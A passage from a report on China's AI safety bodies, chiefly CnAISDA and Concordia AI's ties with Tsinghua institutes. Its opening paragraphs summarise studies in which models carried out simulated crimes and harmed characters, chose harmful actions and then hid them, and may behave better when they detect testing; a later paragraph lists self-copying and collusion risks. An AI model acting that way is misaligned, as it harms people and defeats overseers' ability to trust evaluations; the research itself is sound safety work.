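He Tianxing's VirtualCrime studies misuse differently, by having an AI model play the boss of a criminal gang in a simulated town. The model has to plan and carry out crimes such as theft, robbery and kidnapping, while a second model decides whether each move succeeds and a third updates the simulated world. VirtualCrime has 40 tasks on 11 maps. All eight models tested drew up detailed plans and followed them, and some succeeded often. In some cases they seriously harmed other characters to reach their goal. A simulated robbery is much easier than a real one, so these results are better evidence of the models' willingness to go along with crime than of how useful they would be to a criminal.

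AwarenessBench measures less obviously dangerous abilities, with 14,381 test items on 15 mental functions, including how well a model understands what it knows, other people and its own situation. The researchers want to measure these because some models can now tell when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. They compared 18 models with three groups of people. The best model beat the human average overall, but most were well behind people in self-awareness and in judging their own knowledge. Models that were better at reasoning didn't necessarily do better on AwarenessBench, so developers can't infer a model's awareness from its scores on other tests.

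The 2025 paper on catastrophic decisions comes closest to Yao's second category, loss of control. It describes 14,400 simulations with 12 models in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose a harmful action without any malicious prompt and then tried to hide it, and those with stronger reasoning were often riskier, according to Concordia AI. None of these four projects measures cognitive erosion. Measuring it would require studying AI users over months or years, which might suit I-AIIG's social scientists better than IIIS.

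### Have the early criticisms held up?

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute, by comparison, had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The same authors repeated the criticism in AI Frontiers after WAIC 2025 and added that CnAISDA still had no website in Chinese. No clear sign of a budget has emerged since then. The "experts from CnAISDA" who met the Safe AI Forum in March 2026 could be its own employees or, just as easily, professors from a member institution.

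The Carnegie authors' second complaint was that CnAISDA mostly represented China abroad and didn't test AI models at home. That remains largely true. Testing got much more attention at the July 2026 workshop than at the Paris launch, but the tests belonged to IIIS and the other members. CAICT, for example, has invited Chinese companies to register for its own 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CnAISDA appears to have published no test results under its own name, and there is no sign that it can make a company hand over a model for inspection.

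This matters less if the members do the testing well. China might gain little from another testing team, since CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and IIIS already have their own. A network could usefully get them to agree on common methods, so that a developer whose model fails one institute's test can't just take it to another. Participants at the workshop discussed mutual recognition of standards, but the workshop has not led to any published agreement.

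CnAISDA's relationship with the government, the subject of the third criticism, is now somewhat clearer. At the 2025 plenary Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that the founders had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI noted that no official had publicly confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the Commission might be behind CnAISDA, and Huo's appearance makes that more likely. Which department CnAISDA reports to, if any, and whether officials act on its advice are still unclear.

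## What has Concordia AI done with the Tsinghua institutes?

Concordia AI has worked directly with I-AIIG at least twice. They co-wrote a draft report on AI safety in 2023 and were among the co-hosts of a workshop in Shanghai in 2025. Concordia has also chaired sessions at I-AIIG's annual forum, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin have spoken at Concordia's own events. There is no clear sign of a joint project between Concordia and either IIIS or AIR.

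Much of the English-language record comes from Concordia's own newsletter, which is detailed but not neutral, because Concordia has an interest in showing that it works with well-known people and institutions. I-AIIG's account of the 2024 forum does confirm that Concordia chaired a panel there.

| Contact | Tsinghua's part | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report, December 2023 | I-AIIG and a second Tsinghua centre were co-authors | Joint work between institutions |
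| Shanghai workshop, July 2025 | I-AIIG and CISS were co-hosts | Joint event |
| Hong Kong session, December 2023 | Tsinghua ran the wider forum with HKUST | Concordia chaired part of Tsinghua's event |
| Concordia's WAIC forums, 2024 and 2026 | Xue spoke at both, Zhang at the first | Individual speakers |
| Singapore workshop, December 2024 | None known | Same city and dates as the forum |
| US visits, autumn 2026 | None known | None |

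### The Hong Kong session of 2023

On 9 December 2023, Concordia AI chaired a session on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. Thirteen guests took part, according to Concordia AI. They discussed how scientists and developers could make frontier AI safer, and how national policymakers and the international community could work together to spread its benefits and reduce its risks.

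Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China and a member of I-AIIG's academic committee, opened the session. He said large models showed the beginnings of general intelligence but also hallucinated and lacked robustness. He wanted technical safeguards and rules against misuse and, in the longer term, new kinds of AI that people could interpret.

Most speakers on the first question came from companies and universities. Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic described its safety levels, which require stricter precautions as models become more dangerous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned that some frontier models might be unsuitable for open release, though he didn't think keeping them closed would guarantee safety. Zhou Bowen, a chair professor at Tsinghua, predicted that aligning models with human values would eventually take more computing power than training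 them, so he wanted more spending on alignment.

The panel strongly agreed that testing models was important and that the existing tests were limited. Some participants thought that frontier AI favoured attackers over defenders, so developers would need several layers of protection. One suggestion was that more countries should set up bodies like Britain's AI Safety Institute. CnAISDA was set up fourteen months later, though there is no evidence that this session led to it.

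On the second question, Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law, argued that technical alignment could not replace oversight by outside auditors and other groups. Wan Sie Lee, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, discussed how hard it is to match tests to the level of risk. Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS, and Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, both thought international governance would fail unless governments talked less about competition and more about common interests. The participants agreed that countries needed a shared way to classify AI risks and plan their responses, and that nobody should ignore a risk just because it was speculative.

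Three of the thirteen guests came from Tsinghua: Zhang Bo, Zhou Bowen and Chen Qi. In its account, Concordia doesn't describe any of them as staff of I-AIIG, IIIS or AIR. The session shows that the forum's organisers trusted Concordia to run part of their main event, but it involved little direct exchange between Concordia and the institutes' researchers.

### The draft report

Concordia closed the session by releasing a draft report in Chinese, "Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety". Concordia co-wrote it with I-AIIG, Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center, and the governance research centre at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The draft discusses possible safety practices for companies that develop frontier models, along with relevant policies in China and abroad. Concordia's English announcement doesn't list the practices.

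This is the closest known cooperation between Concordia and Tsinghua. Four organisations put their names to one text on how developers should run their safety work, a subject that needs both engineers and policy scholars. The four included I-AIIG and a Tsinghua centre that works on large models. I-AIIG doesn't seem to have collaborated like this with AIR or IIIS. However, the text lists its authors by institution, which doesn't show who did the writing.

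Concordia was still collecting comments from experts and planned to publish a final version in 2024. There is no clear sign that one appeared. Later work by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory covers similar topics, so it may reuse some of the draft.

### The workshop on AI emergencies

I-AIIG and Concordia worked together again in July 2025, when they co-hosted a workshop called "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI" on the sidelines of WAIC with CISS, the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Concordia said the participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and Concordia did not report any conclusions.

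The subject was close to CnAISDA's Paris proposal for early warnings. Inviting foreign experts made sense because any such warning would have to reach people in other countries who could act on it.

There were six co-hosts, so each may have contributed little more than its name and some invitations. Xiao Qian helps run both of the Tsinghua bodies involved and could have arranged for them to join, so their involvement may be less significant than it looks.

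The partnership did not become a regular part of WAIC, at least publicly. I-AIIG and CISS again co-hosted CnAISDA's closed-door workshop there in July 2026, but I-AIIG doesn't list Concordia as a co-host. Concordia also wasn't a named organiser of I-AIIG's public forum on the same day.

### Tsinghua speakers at Concordia's forums

Concordia AI runs its own forum at WAIC. Speakers at the 2024 forum, held on 5 July, included Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Yoshua Bengio, and officials and researchers from several countries. Concordia AI does not name any Tsinghua institute as a co-host.

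Zhang, then dean of AIR, spoke about loss of control, misuse, AI in robots and other physical machines, and existential risks from artificial general intelligence. He proposed stricter rules for riskier systems, ways to identify AI-generated content, clear red lines and better international communication. He also suggested that 10% of AI research and development should go towards safety.

That is much less than the one-third share Zhang had endorsed at the first IDAIS meeting and again in the *Science* paper, published only weeks earlier. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported the higher figure at the same forum. Zhang may have thought companies were more likely to accept 10%, or he may never have felt strongly about the exact share. His speech at Concordia's forum probably reflects his own view better than a statement he signed with two dozen other people.

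Xue said rapid technical progress and geopolitical rivalry were worsening the tension between developing AI and governing it. He called for more safety research, flexible regulation, self-regulation by industry and more cooperation between technical experts.

A Concordia researcher then moderated a conversation between him and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Both men accepted that the American and Chinese governments might have had different expectations of their official talks on AI. Xue said that China wanted a place in global discussions and would include others in its own initiatives. They also agreed on the value of meetings between experts outside official channels, of which Concordia's forum was an example.

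It is unclear whether anyone from Tsinghua spoke at the 2025 edition. By Concordia's count, that year's WAIC had 16 forums on AI safety and governance, so scholars as prominent as Xue and Zhang had many chances to speak.

Xue returned for the 2026 edition on 19 July, the day after speaking at both I-AIIG's forum and the CnAISDA workshop. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists him alongside Bengio, Zhou Bowen, the American social scientist Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. Their topics included models that anyone can download, AI systems that improve themselves, and global governance.

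Concordia also used the forum to release research it had done with other institutions and companies. Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) doesn't name these partners, so a Tsinghua body could be among them. One release was a draft report on how governments and developers should respond to emergencies caused by frontier AI. There is no sign that I-AIIG worked on it, though the workshop the year before would have made it a natural partner.

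Another release was the second version of Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks more than 80 models from 16 companies. It covers five risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August Concordia's risk scores had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what it considered a key threshold.

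This brings Concordia's work close to IIIS's safety tests. There is no sign that the two organisations compare results, though doing so could be useful. Concordia has also built a database of more than 200 safety benchmarks. Even if some are from IIIS, Concordia could have added them without the institute's help.

### Meetings in the same place

Concordia AI held a closed-door workshop on AI safety testing in Singapore on 3 December 2024, during I-AIIG's forum there. Its co-host was the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean organisation that promotes AI testing, rather than a Tsinghua institute. Concordia AI says more than 20 specialists from over six countries attended, but did not publish their names. Some may well have come from Tsinghua, since many of its scholars were already in Singapore.

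Participants thought it might be too early for formal international testing standards because the science was still changing. They preferred to let different methods develop and to build open sets of tests together. They also suggested that developers could limit access to dangerous biological knowledge to users whose identity and purpose they had checked, and that regulators could reward companies for reporting accidents, because harsh penalties might discourage reporting.

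Zhang Ya-Qin and Brian Tse have also appeared on the same panel, at a session on governing advanced AI, according to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that Zhang wanted more research on where to draw red lines and that Tse proposed an international effort to define them.

### A closer partner in Shanghai

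Concordia has done more with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a founding member of CnAISDA, than with any part of Tsinghua. The laboratory co-wrote the 2023 draft. In July 2025 the two released version 1.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia describes as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI.

Under the framework, developers identify possible dangers, set thresholds, test and assess their models against them, reduce the risks and decide who is responsible for each step. The thresholds are either early warning indicators, which show that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, or red lines, which mark what developers must not allow. The framework applies both to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and AI systems that deceive people, copy themselves, collude with each other or carry out AI research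 without human control.

The laboratory then used the framework to test 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed any of these thresholds. Concordia's technical staff contributed to the resulting report. Concordia and Tsinghua have no comparable project.

Concordia's 2024 forum showed the same difference, with four of the laboratory's researchers and managers speaking, compared with two people from Tsinghua. One of the four was Zhou Bowen, who gave the closing speech as the laboratory's director. Seven months earlier, he had appeared at the Hong Kong session as a Tsinghua professor. At least one of Concordia's links with the laboratory is therefore with someone it first dealt with publicly as a Tsinghua scholar.

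The laboratory may also be a better fit for Concordia. It builds and tests large models, so it can apply a risk framework directly. I-AIIG's work is more like Concordia's, since both write about policy and bring Chinese and foreign experts together. They have good reason to invite each other to events, but less need for each other's skills.

### The American visits of 2026

Concordia's contacts abroad don't seem to depend on Tsinghua either. In October 2026, a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed its staff on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), a local news report that draws on Politico. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and took part in a private AI conference in Berkeley and events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind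 has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could work together to slow the development of more powerful AI. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Maxwell doesn't mention anyone from Tsinghua in the delegation or at the meetings.
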